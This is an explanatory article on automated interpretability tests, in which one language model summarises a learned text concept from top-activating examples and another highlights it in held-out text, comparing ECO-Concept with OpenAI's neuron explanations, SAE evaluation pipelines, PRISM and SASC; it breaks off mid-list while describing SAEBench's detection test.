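# Testing whether a learned text concept is understandable: a language model summarises it, then highlights it in new text

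## The test and the ideas behind it

A neural network that learns from text picks up patterns that nobody labelled for it. Some match things people already talk about, such as legal language or the colour of a drink, while others match nothing anyone could name. The summarise-and-highlight test is an automated way to tell the two apart. One language model writes a short summary of what the texts that most strongly activate a pattern have in common. Another language model uses the summary to mark the words that fit it in new texts. If it marks the same words that the network responds to, a short description was enough to convey the pattern. The fullest published version of the test is in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), as part of a text classifier named ECO-Concept. The test descends from a procedure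 that OpenAI researchers built in 2023 for single neurons, and most of the evidence on how far to trust such tests comes from that older line of work.

### What a learned concept is

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on both the token and the surrounding text. A learned concept is something in the network that responds to only some of these vectors. It may be a single neuron, a direction in the space of vectors, or a prototype vector with which the network compares each token. Each of these forms gives one number per token, called the activation, which measures how strongly the concept responds to that token.

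ECO-Concept's classifier has 20 prototypes, one for each concept. They start as random vectors, and training adjusts them while the classifier learns its task, such as deciding whether a beer review is positive. The network computes how well each token's vector matches each prototype, then normalises the matches across the prototypes, so a token that matches one concept strongly scores low on the others. Each concept then has an activation between 0 and 1 on each token. This mechanism, slot attention, comes from object recognition in images, where the "slots" represent different objects instead of different concepts.

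A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces its concepts, which researchers call features, from a model that already exists. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons and trained a second network to rewrite the layer's state **x** as a sum of a few entries from a larger dictionary:

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁(**x**)**d**₁ + f₂(**x**)**d**₂ + …

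Each **d** is a direction in the layer, each f is the activation of the feature with that direction, and **b** is a constant offset. To get a feature's activation, the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of the layer's values, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. A penalty during training keeps most activations at zero on any given token. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely has 4,096 features. A well-known feature that Anthropic found in its larger model Claude 3 Sonnet responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek.

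Neither kind of training refers to human understanding. The classifier's training rewards correct labels (along with some tidiness among the prototypes), and the autoencoder's rewards an accurate rewriting with few active features. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A simple example shows why training can favour such a neuron, which researchers call polysemantic. Suppose that a text always contains exactly one of four equally common patterns, A to D, that each pattern is followed by its own token, and that the model has a single neuron which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the next token is certain when it fires and one of three equally likely tokens when it doesn't, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both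 A and B, there are always two equally likely tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

The calculation is about next-token prediction, but ECO-Concept's classifier also trains on a cross-entropy loss, so a similar pressure presumably exists there. Sun and colleagues do not claim that all their concepts mean something. They tried between 10 and 50 concepts per classifier and found no number at which every concept had a meaning. With 20 concepts, more than half clearly had one.

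The word "concept" causes some confusion because papers define it differently. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), uses it for a human-understandable description of something a model has learned. Sun and colleagues use it for the learned thing, whether or not people can understand it. The test needs the second definition because it checks whether a concept is understandable, which the first definition assumes.

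### One run of the test

Sun and colleagues trained one of their classifiers on beer reviews to predict whether the reviewer's overall rating was above 3. The reviewers had also rated appearance, aroma, palate and taste. As an invented example, suppose that concept 7 in this classifier responds to words about how the beer looks. The classifier never received the label "appearance", and a researcher who inspects it finds only the concept's number and a set of activations.

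The researcher runs the classifier over a large collection of reviews and picks out those that activate concept 7 most strongly. The researcher gives some of these top-activating examples to the summariser, the language model that writes the description, and keeps the rest as held-out text. The summariser's input gives each token with its activation, which is high for "amber", "cloudy" and "lacing" and near zero for "caramel" and "bottle". It outputs the description "words describing how the beer looks".

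Now the marker, a separate language model, gets this summary and a held-out review, without any activations. It returns 1 for each token that it judges to belong to the concept and 0 for each that does not. On the fragment "Hazy gold, thick foam, bitter finish" the outcome might look like this:

| Token | Hazy | gold | , | thick | foam | , | bitter | finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
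| Activation of concept 7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mark | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The marks fall on the four tokens with the highest activations, so the agreement is good. The widest gap is at "thick", where the concept activates weakly but the marker had to choose yes or no. The middling activation is not unreasonable, because "thick" can describe the look of the foam or the feel of the beer in the mouth. The researcher repeats the comparison over many held-out reviews, expresses the agreement as a number, and does the same for the other concepts.

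Suppose concept 12 has its highest activations on "hazy", "Tuesday" and "although". The summariser either reports no common theme or gives a vague summary such as "descriptive words in reviews". A marker given that vague summary will mark half the review, and its marks will correspond little to the activations.

### Why agreement should count for anything

The marker is given neither the activations nor the summariser's examples. Its only information about the particular concept is the summary, which ECO-Concept limits to ten words. To measure comprehensibility, Sun and colleagues therefore define it as a concept's ability "to be summarized and reconstructed using natural language". The text has to be new because a summary could otherwise succeed by listing the words in the examples, without capturing what they have in common.

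A summary can also sound right and still cover too many cases or too few. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, illustrates this with a feature that activates on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers all of the feature's activations, but also many cases where it is inactive. The description "the word stop after don't" covers only cases where the feature activates, but misses the ones with "won't". Finding either mistake requires comparing the description with the feature's activations on further text.

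Good agreement is stronger evidence than poor agreement. When the marks match on a fair sample of new text, a short description evidently conveys the concept, at least to a language model. When they don't match, the concept may be a jumble, but the summariser may also have missed an obvious pattern, or the marker may have applied a good summary carelessly. A single coherent concept would also fail the test if humans did not understand it or had no words for it, and OpenAI's summary of the 2023 work suggested that a neuron might represent such a concept.

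Even good agreement can have another explanation. Feldhus and Kopf object that the language model applying the description is itself opaque, so a high score may reflect that model's skill at pattern-matching rather than the quality of the description. A model told only to look for concepts in beer reviews might well mark "hazy" and "foam" without a summary. The test also uses language models in place of human readers. Whether people would do as well with the same summary is an empirical question that the reasoning above doesn't settle.

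### From GPT-2 neurons to text classifiers

Before 2023, researchers who wanted to know what a neuron responded to had to look through examples by hand, which is impractical for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to do this instead. Nick Cammarata had the initial idea of asking GPT-4 for explanations, and William Saunders devised the first version of the procedure for checking them.

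Their loop has three steps. In the explanation step, GPT-4 reads text excerpts with the neuron's activation on every token and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. The excerpts came from the 20 inputs with the highest activations out of 50,000, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024). *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) adds that GPT-4 saw five excerpts at a time, each 64 tokens long. In the simulation step, GPT-4 reads the explanation and some further text and predicts an activation for each token. The scoring step computes the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly together and around 0 when they are unrelated.

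Bills and colleagues ran the loop on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) later audited the results in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and put the figure at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI wrote that the vast majority of the explanations score poorly. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations and fell steeply as the model being explained grew larger. GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those written by humans.

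Bills and colleagues also checked the score by replacing a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measuring how far the model's output shifted. This takes a lot of compute at scale, but Atkinson and Feucht report that correlation was a reasonable substitute for it, and that human judges tended to prefer the explanations with higher scores.

One experiment suggested that the low scores were partly due to studying individual neurons. In one layer, where neurons scored 0.147 on average, Bills and colleagues searched for arbitrary directions that GPT-4 could explain well, adjusting each direction step by step to raise its score. The directions they found averaged 0.718, so the layer contained patterns that a language model could describe but that did not line up with individual neurons.

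Sparse autoencoders look for such directions without using the score, and the loop soon became a standard way to evaluate them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the loop to features from two small models, with GPT-4 as explainer and the cheaper GPT-3.5 as simulator. The features scored well above neurons and random directions in the early layers, but this advantage had almost vanished by the last layer. GPT-4 described one feature as "legal terms and court case references", which scored 0.19. Another description, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, slightly worse than no relation. Plausible descriptions like these are easy to produce, and without the simulation step there would have been no reason to doubt them.

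*Jumping Ahead* (2024), a paper on a newer type of SAE, described explaining and then predicting activations as the most prominent automated way to rate features. In 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* still called the framework of Bills and colleagues dominant.

Sun and colleagues applied the idea to a text classifier's own concepts in 2025, and cite the OpenAI work as the approach they followed. They kept the summary and the held-out examples, but replaced the marker's graded predictions with highlights, a yes or no for each token, which is closer to how a person would mark up text. They also used the result in training so that the classifier would learn concepts that are easier to describe. They say earlier work on such classifiers had people judge the concepts only after training.

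### Understandable, faithful, useful

Comprehensibility is how well a person can grasp what a concept responds to, whereas faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes and uses. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The description "full stops" is easy to understand and may be entirely accurate about the input, but it doesn't distinguish between a neuron that signals that the next word needs a capital letter and one that adds one to a count of sentences.

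Huang and colleagues describe this as the difference between a concept that a model encodes and one that it uses, and they tested GPT-2 XL's neurons for both. To test encoding, they sampled 300 explanations with scores of at least 0.8, collected phrases that fitted each explanation, and checked whether the neuron activated. The neurons activated on 64% of these phrases, but one explained as "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday". The explanations also covered only half of the phrases that did activate the neurons.

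An explanation with such gaps can score above 0.8 because the original score rested on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five drawn at random. For example, if a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation reads "the years 2000 and 2001", the mistake can show up only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about half a percent.

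To test whether the model uses the neuron, Huang and colleagues gave it prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's value with the value it takes on a prompt with a different year. If the model relied on the neuron for the year, its answer should change to match the new year. They found little or no such effect, even for the neurons whose explanations scored highest. I think this is the more serious of the two results, because a better sample of test sentences would not fix it.

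ECO-Concept's classifier computes its verdict only from the summed activations of its concepts, so the concepts are used by construction, whereas a neuron or an SAE feature may not be. The summary can still mislead. Suppose the invented concept 7 responds more strongly to flattering words about a beer's looks than to unflattering ones. The summary "words describing how the beer looks" would produce good agreement on most reviews but omit this preference for flattering words, which makes the concept useful for predicting a rating.

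An explanation can be clear and correct but still not useful to a person, because it describes something nobody needed to know. OpenAI remarked that most of its well-explained neurons are "not very interesting". Measuring usefulness requires a task for people to do with the explanations. Sun and colleagues, for example, had participants predict the classifier's output with and without its explanations, in an experiment separate from the comparison of marks and activations.

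## Choosing examples and writing the summary

In ECO-Concept, GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, writes the summary. It receives a concept's 10 top-activating texts, with the activation of every token, and returns either a summary of at most ten words or the phrase "No relation found". Other versions of the test choose and present examples differently, which can lead to quite a different summary of the same concept.

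### What the instructions are for

Sun and colleagues print their prompt for film reviews. It begins with the classifier's task, which is to decide whether a review is positive or negative. This helps the summariser choose between several features the examples share. If a concept responds to "gripping", "tedious" and "charming", GPT-4o could call them adjectives, but it is more likely to call them judgements of the film if the prompt states the task. The same context might also lead it to attribute sentiment to a concept that only responds to exclamation marks.

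The prompt then instructs GPT-4o to look at all the strongly activated parts and "think deeply" about how they relate before deciding whether all of them can represent one consistent concept. This order should keep it from choosing a theme after the first review. The prompt also defines any activation above zero as a match, and a higher activation as a stronger match.

Some evidence on these details comes from EleutherAI's related pipeline for SAE features, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Its summariser, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, reads ordinary passages with delimiters around the active tokens and the activations listed after each passage. Paulo and colleagues rated the descriptions in several ways, including detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model uses the description to identify which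 whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether marks already placed in a passage fit the description. Guessing gives about 0.5 on both. Leaving the activations out of the summariser's prompt lowered the median fuzzing score only from 0.76 to 0.75, and asking for step-by-step reasoning left it at 0.76. The instruction to think deeply may therefore make little difference in ECO-Concept too, although its concepts and summariser are different.

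Ten words are too few to list the words in the examples, so GPT-4o has to name what they share. The limit also suits human readers, and Paulo and colleagues likewise believe that shorter descriptions are generally more useful. But it means that a concept with a precise but complicated condition gets a loose summary.

The instructions let the language model answer "No relation found" because a model that has to name a common theme will usually come up with one. This option has larger consequences than the other instructions, and the end of this section returns to it.

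### How many examples, and how much of each

A text has one activation per token, so ranking texts requires a single number for each. Suppose one beer review has a single token at 0.9 and zeros elsewhere, while a much longer one has thirty tokens at 0.3 and zeros elsewhere. Ranking by the highest activation puts the first review ahead and favours sharp, isolated responses. Ranking by the sum of activations puts the second ahead (9 against 0.9) and favours long texts. Sun and colleagues write only that they take the texts with the highest attention values, which could mean either method.

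Using more than ten examples would probably not help much. Paulo and colleagues varied the number of examples and the way of choosing them, and scored the resulting descriptions on more than 500 SAE features. The embedding score in the last column measures how well a small model can pick out the activating passages by their similarity to the description.

| What the summariser read | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
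|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 20 examples | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Only top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal shares from each activation level | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| (Description of a random feature) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

These are medians, and scores vary far more between features than between methods. With 40 examples, for instance, the middle half of the fuzzing scores runs from 0.67 to 0.86. The choice of summariser also made little difference above a certain size. Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers all scored 0.75 or 0.76 on fuzzing, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.70.

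Each of these examples is a window of 32 tokens, whereas ECO-Concept's are whole reviews. Ten reviews contain more text than ten windows, and each review often has several strong activations. But activations within one review are less independent, because they come from one writer describing one beer. Short windows allow more examples in the same amount of text, but they leave out distant text that some features depend on. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to describe such features badly. Modest changes in window length had little effect on their scores, which is some reassurance for ordinary features but not for those that depend on distant text.

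Whole texts matter more in ECO-Concept than they would for a GPT-style model. Such a model reads from left to right, so an activation can depend only on the token itself and earlier text, and some summary prompts include this fact. ECO-Concept uses RoBERTa, which reads in both directions, so the activation on "thick" can depend on "mouthfeel" even when "mouthfeel" comes later. A researcher who borrows a prompt from the literature on neurons should check it for the left-to-right claim, which would be false here.

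The summariser might also benefit from examples in which the concept does not activate. ECO-Concept's lists contain some contrast, since a review with "amber" at 0.9 and "caramel" at 0 shows that the concept isn't about flavour. But all ten reviews activate the concept strongly, so GPT-4o may never see a review where a likely-looking word fails to activate it. Random reviews would seldom include one. Paulo and colleagues describe the same problem in scoring, where a random passage rarely contains the relevant token in a different context because most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the text. They suggest using passages that activate a similar feature. For a prototype classifier, the equivalent would be the top examples of the concept with the nearest prototype. Neither ECO-Concept nor the EleutherAI pipeline gives its summariser such counterexamples, so it is unclear how much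 they would improve the summaries.

### The strongest examples or the whole range

The table shows only a small difference between using top examples and using a broader sample, but it doesn't show two opposite kinds of failure. One feature that Paulo and colleagues examined responds most strongly to the word "buffer". Given the top examples, Llama described it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Given a sample of the whole range, it wrote a description that also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The broader description scored 0.95 on fuzzing, compared with 0.80 for the narrower one. The weaker activations showed that the feature responds at least partly to a string of letters, which the top examples did not reveal.

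For another feature, the broader sample made the summary worse. Llama recognised descriptions of food, often leftovers, in the top examples, and this summary scored 0.89. Its summary of the broader sample was a vague sentence about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.57, not much better than guessing. Weak activations are often noisy, and here they obscured a pattern that was clear in the top examples.

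Across all the features, descriptions written from the top examples were better at excluding passages that do not activate the feature, but they missed more of the passages that activate it weakly. Paulo and colleagues found these misses only because they scored each description on ten examples from each tenth of the activation range. Scores on the strongest examples alone would not have shown them. ECO-Concept has this weakness because Sun and colleagues take both the summariser's examples and the held-out ones from the texts with the highest activations.

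Weak activations matter in ECO-Concept because its classifier adds up a concept's activations over the whole text, so ten tokens at 0.1 contribute as much as one token at 1.0. A summary that fits only the strong activations can therefore leave out much of what the concept contributes. A better procedure would be to write one summary from the strongest activations and another from the whole range, then test both on held-out text from the whole range. The buffer feature would keep its broad description and the food feature its narrow one, but the broad description has 29 words, so a ten-word limit would have excluded it.

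### One neuron, three apparent meanings

Texts are "top-activating" only relative to the collection they were drawn from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the choice of collection matters. The researchers studied BERT, an older Google language model closely related to RoBERTa. They fed it sentences from four collections, took one vector for each sentence, and read the sentences that most activated a given neuron.

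Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Among sentences from a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, its top examples were historical statements that open with a date. In a collection of novels, they were sentences in which a character takes something out of a pocket or a briefcase. A summariser shown any one of these sets would have found a clear theme, but its summary would have been wrong about the other two. This was common among the neurons the researchers examined, which showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections.

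Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction also tend to lie close together, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences in another collection resemble each other in a different way.

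They tested this by asking people to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sets were chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 82% of the sets from random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. So ten top examples with a common theme are weak evidence that a unit represents that theme, because an arbitrary direction would produce them about as often. These results concern human readers and whole sentences, and a summariser that sees an activation for each token has more information. But the geometry is the same when a summariser reads ten top reviews.

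The collection can also lack the relevant texts. When Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with 131,000 features on 10 million tokens of web text, 15% of the features never activated. On a collection closer to the model's training data, the share was only 1%. The features that did activate were about equally easy to describe in both collections, with median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76.

Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test every interpretation on several datasets. If an ECO-Concept classifier is used only on beer reviews, its concept summaries may only need to hold for beer reviews. The narrow summaries become a problem if someone applies the classifier to wine reviews and assumes they still hold. Repeating the summary step on the wine reviews would be an easy check, and two different summaries of the same concept would suggest that the concept is broader than either.

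### Concepts with several meanings

Neuron 221 appeared to have one meaning in each collection, but a polysemantic concept has several meanings within a single collection. ECO-Concept's prompt doesn't handle this case well. If half of the top examples describe how the beer looks and the other half mention its price, GPT-4o might find no relation, name only one of the themes, or give a vague summary such as "facts about the beer".

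Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, deal with this by sorting the examples before anyone summarises them. Their method, PRISM, works on neurons and SAE features and has three steps:

1. From a large web corpus, PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts whose mean activation lies in the top 1%.
2. A separate language model turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, divides the vectors into five groups.
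3. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 strongest excerpts from each group, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes one description per group.

If the five descriptions of one neuron are similar, the neuron probably has a single meaning. PRISM measures this by the average similarity between the descriptions. Seven people who labelled the same groups for eight features largely agreed with this measure. One neuron that earlier work had called "possibly monosemantic" responded to a wide variety of things.

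To check the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues reversed the usual test. A language model wrote ten new texts to fit each description, and they compared the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 unrelated texts. The score, called AUROC, is the share of the 10,000 possible pairs in which the text written to the description activates the neuron more. Chance is 0.5. They scored about 60 units in each model:

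| Units | Best other method, one description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| SAE features in GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SAE features in Gemma 2 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The neuron score in the last column is high partly because it is the best of five, which would beat a single score on average even if all five descriptions were meaningless. Each description is scored on only ten texts, so the scores are noisy, and by a rough calculation the best of five meaningless descriptions would reach about 0.61 by luck. The measured figure is higher. The preprint of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports that the best of five scored 0.65 when GPT-2 XL's neurons were given descriptions of other neurons. This is the appropriate baseline for the 0.85,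 which is still well above it. The baseline is also about the same as the 0.64 scored by the single descriptions that GPT-4 had written for these neurons in the OpenAI work. For SAE features there is no sign that five descriptions help, perhaps because the SAE had already separated most of the meanings.

In the same preprint, descriptions based on the top quarter of excerpts by activation were as good as those based on the top 1%. Descriptions based on the bottom quarter scored 0.69, almost the same as the 0.68 for Gemini's descriptions of randomly grouped sentences.

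The number of groups is a compromise, because adding groups raised the score of the best description but lowered the average score by splitting coherent patterns. Kopf and colleagues also concede that, with a fixed number of groups, the descriptions may miss some of a unit's important meanings.

In ECO-Concept, a researcher could cluster a concept's top reviews, write a summary for each group, and give the marker all of the summaries joined by "or". This would help with concepts that have two or three clear meanings, but a longer list of alternatives fits more words by accident, and with enough alternatives almost any jumble can be described. It's also unclear whether a concept that means "appearance or price" is comprehensible. Sun and colleagues imply that it isn't, because their prompt specifies one consistent concept. Still, someone who wants to know why the classifier rejected a review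 would learn more from the two summaries than from "No relation found".

### The verdict that a concept has no meaning

When GPT-4o answers "No relation found", ECO-Concept doesn't send the concept to the marker. It proceeds as if the marker had marked nothing, and training then pushes the concept's activations down. Sun and colleagues also report the share of concepts with an identifiable meaning, which ranged from 12 of 20 for restaurant reviews, news on Twitter and scientific citations to 17 of 20 for beer reviews. GPT-4o's judgement of ten texts therefore determines whether a concept is counted in that share and also affects how it is trained.

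That judgement can err in either direction. Readers easily find meaning where there is none. When Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of random sentences, both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the sets, and only one did in another 38%. Language models find such patterns at least as readily. PRISM prompts the model for a common pattern without giving it a way to decline, and one of Gemini's descriptions begins "Rope access, locations in Arkansas, educational courses, probation terms, Nigerian aid". ECO-Concept's escape phrase should prevent this sort of answer, but it can't prevent a plausible summary of a coincidence. Poor agreement on held-out text may still expose such a summary when the marker applies it.

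The opposite mistake is harder to catch. GPT-4o may overlook a pattern in grammar or punctuation, or reject a concept because it has two meanings. It may also take too literally the prompt's requirement that *all* the strongly activated parts fit. If 95% of a concept's top texts share a theme, the chance that ten of them all do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a strict summariser would reject this good concept about four times in ten. With 40 examples, it would do so almost nine times in ten. A different draw of examples could change the result, just as the food feature was clear from one sample and obscure from another.

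Sun and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with the summaries, and the average ratings were above 4 out of 5 on every task. However, the raters saw three top examples for each concept, and an average over all concepts does not show how often they disagreed with a "No relation found". A more direct check would be to ask GPT-4o for its best guess even when it finds no relation, and then have the marker use that guess to highlight held-out text. If the highlights matched the activations, the concept would have a meaning that GPT-4o had failed to report.

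## Having a model mark the concept in new text

When GPT-4o finds a theme, ECO-Concept passes the summary to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, which marks the matching tokens in 100 texts per concept. With 20 concepts, this produces up to 2,000 marked texts per round. Sun and colleagues write that cost kept them from marking more.

### The instructions to the marker

Like the summary prompt, the highlighting prompt for film reviews begins with the classifier's task. It adds that each concept focuses on specific elements of a short document. GPT-4o-mini must return 1 for tokens related to the summarised concept and 0 for the rest. The prompt ends with an instruction to consider each token carefully and "not return 1 for all the tokens in the document".

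The warning is sensible because "related" is a loose criterion. Suppose the summary is "quality of the acting" and the review contains the sentence "She is convincing in a difficult role". A strict marker would mark only "convincing", while a generous one would add "she", "difficult" and "role". The warning rules out marking the whole sentence but doesn't help the marker choose between these two readings. The prompt also contains no worked example, so it doesn't show GPT-4o-mini whether the concept tends to respond to single words or to whole phrases.

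A mark of 1 or 0 can't show how strongly a token belongs to the concept. Paulo and colleagues argue that this loses little for SAE features. A feature is inactive on nearly all text, so predicting zero where it is inactive and its average strength where it is active would capture most of the variation. The argument partly applies to ECO-Concept, because its normalisation also ties each token to only a few concepts.

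Using a small language model to highlight the concept probably lowers the scores. Paulo and colleagues found that a smaller model did so even on tests simpler than free highlighting. Some of ECO-Concept's summaries may therefore be better than GPT-4o-mini's highlighting suggests.

### Other ways to test a summary

Free highlighting is one of several tests that researchers have built on the same idea. The tests differ in how much work the language model has to do, which affects how much they cost to run and which mistakes they can detect.

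Simulation, the original OpenAI test, requires the most from the language model because the model must make a graded prediction for every token. In the simplest version, the model writes these predictions one token at a time. To save compute, researchers can instead put the whole text into one prompt and read all the predictions from the probabilities that the model assigns to the prompt's tokens. According to Paulo and colleagues, the providers of the leading closed models don't give access to these probabilities, so this method requires an open model.

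In detection, the prompt contains the description and five passages in random order, and the language model returns a list of five ones and zeros. Fuzzing uses the same format, but each passage already has some tokens between delimiters, and the answer is 1 only if every delimited token fits the description. Both prompts include worked examples with answers. Paulo and colleagues estimated what each test needs to score one description on 100 passages, and what it would cost for 100,000 features:

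| Test | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Their comparison doesn't include free highlighting, but we can roughly estimate its output. If each passage has 32 tokens, the marker returns 3,200 marks for 100 passages, which is more than ten times the output of detection but a small fraction of what token-by-token simulation requires.

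Detection takes little compute because it ignores where in the passage the concept responds. A description can therefore be wrong about which token the concept responds to and still pick out the right passages. This would be a serious weakness for ECO-Concept, whose texts are whole reviews. Nearly every beer review mentions how the beer looks, so a yes or no for the entire review would provide little information about a concept for appearance.

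Fuzzing checks individual tokens, but only those already marked. It doesn't test whether other tokens should have been marked too, and its difficulty depends on where the wrong marks fall. The placement of the marks may also give the answer away, which control experiments can test. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature for web addresses containing query parameters, whose description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing passages had marks either on links or on text that was obviously not a link, so they were easy to tell apart. In simulation, the language model had to work out which parts of the address the feature responds to, and it mostly failed.

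Another of their features responds to words such as "is" in formal, explanatory sentences. Llama's description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The description identifies the right kind of word but is too vague about the context, so Llama could recognise correct marks but could not tell which passages with such a verb activate the feature.

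Across 800 descriptions of SAE features, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation and 0.73 with detection, while detection and simulation correlated at only 0.44. Fuzzing and simulation may agree because both depend on finding the right tokens. That explanation is more likely than Llama making the same mistakes as the scorer in both tests, because when Paulo and colleagues used Claude as the simulator for 100 of the features, the correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75. Free highlighting also depends on finding the right tokens, so its results presumably resemble those of simulation more than those of detection.

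A different approach reverses the direction of the test. The language model writes new text from the description, and the researcher checks whether the concept responds. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, call their version SASC, for "Summarize and Score". It works on anything that turns a text into a single number:

1. SASC runs all the three-word sequences in a collection through the module, takes 30 at random from the 50 with the highest responses, and has GPT-3 write five candidate explanations.
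2. For each candidate, GPT-3 writes ten sentences that fit the explanation and ten that do not.
3. SASC computes the average response to each set, subtracts the second average from the first, and divides by σ, the standard deviation of the module's response to the original collection. It keeps the candidate with the highest result.

For example, if a concept's average response is 3 on sentences about how beer looks and 1 on the unrelated sentences, and σ is 1, the explanation scores 2σ. To test whether such scores can be trusted, Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial modules whose meaning they knew in advance. SASC recovered the correct meaning for 88% of them, but only 75% without the scoring step, so the responses to the generated sentences helped pick the better explanations. PRISM checks its descriptions in much the same way.

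This test needs only 20 short texts per explanation and doesn't require lining up marks with tokens. However, the generated sentences cover only what is in the explanation. If a concept responds to both appearance and price, an explanation that includes only appearance can still score well. An explanation that is too broad can also score well, as long as the concept responds to some of the sentences. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SASC describes only the inputs with the largest responses. Free highlighting on real text can expose both kinds of mistake if the text contains the relevant cases.

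### Why the choice of texts matters most

ECO-Concept's held-out texts also come from the strongest examples, so they can show whether the concept responds where the summary applies. They are much less informative about texts where the summary applies but the concept does not respond.

Suppose an invented concept responds to praise for the taste of a beer, and GPT-4o summarises it as "positive words". The table compares the marks this summary would produce with those from a more accurate one, "praise for the taste". The last text is a near miss, a text that resembles what the concept responds to but does not activate it.

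| Text | Tokens that activate the concept | Marks for "positive words" | Marks for "praise for the taste" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top example: "Delicious malt, superb flavour, tasty finish" | Delicious, superb, tasty | Delicious, superb, tasty | Delicious, superb, tasty |
| Random text: "Bought on sale at a great little shop" | none | great | none |
| Near miss: "Gorgeous colour, superb head, lovely lacing" | none | Gorgeous, superb, lovely | none |

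Both summaries produce the same marks on the top example, so a hundred more texts like it would raise confidence in "positive words" without showing that this summary is wrong. One of the marks it produces in the random text is mistaken, as are all of its marks in the near miss, including the one on "superb", which activates the concept in the top example.

Real reviews are longer than these fragments. A reviewer who loves the taste of a beer may well praise the foam too, in which case a top example contains a near miss. ECO-Concept's use of whole reviews therefore gives some protection against broad summaries. But these near misses occur only by chance, and the protection is weakest when the reviews with the highest activations contain little besides the concept.

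Researchers choose the strongest examples because most concepts are inactive on most tokens. A random sample therefore yields many zeros and few activations, and a researcher who can test only 100 texts would learn little from it about whether the summary covers the concept. Paulo and colleagues describe the heavy use of top examples in simulation as a way to reduce the variance of the score with little computation. However, it biases the score in favour of broad summaries.

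Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight measures for comparing sparse autoencoders, use a mixture that leans the other way. Their detection test covers 1,000 features per autoencoder, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For each feature it reads 14 passages in random order:

- ten drawn at random,
- the two with the highest activations,
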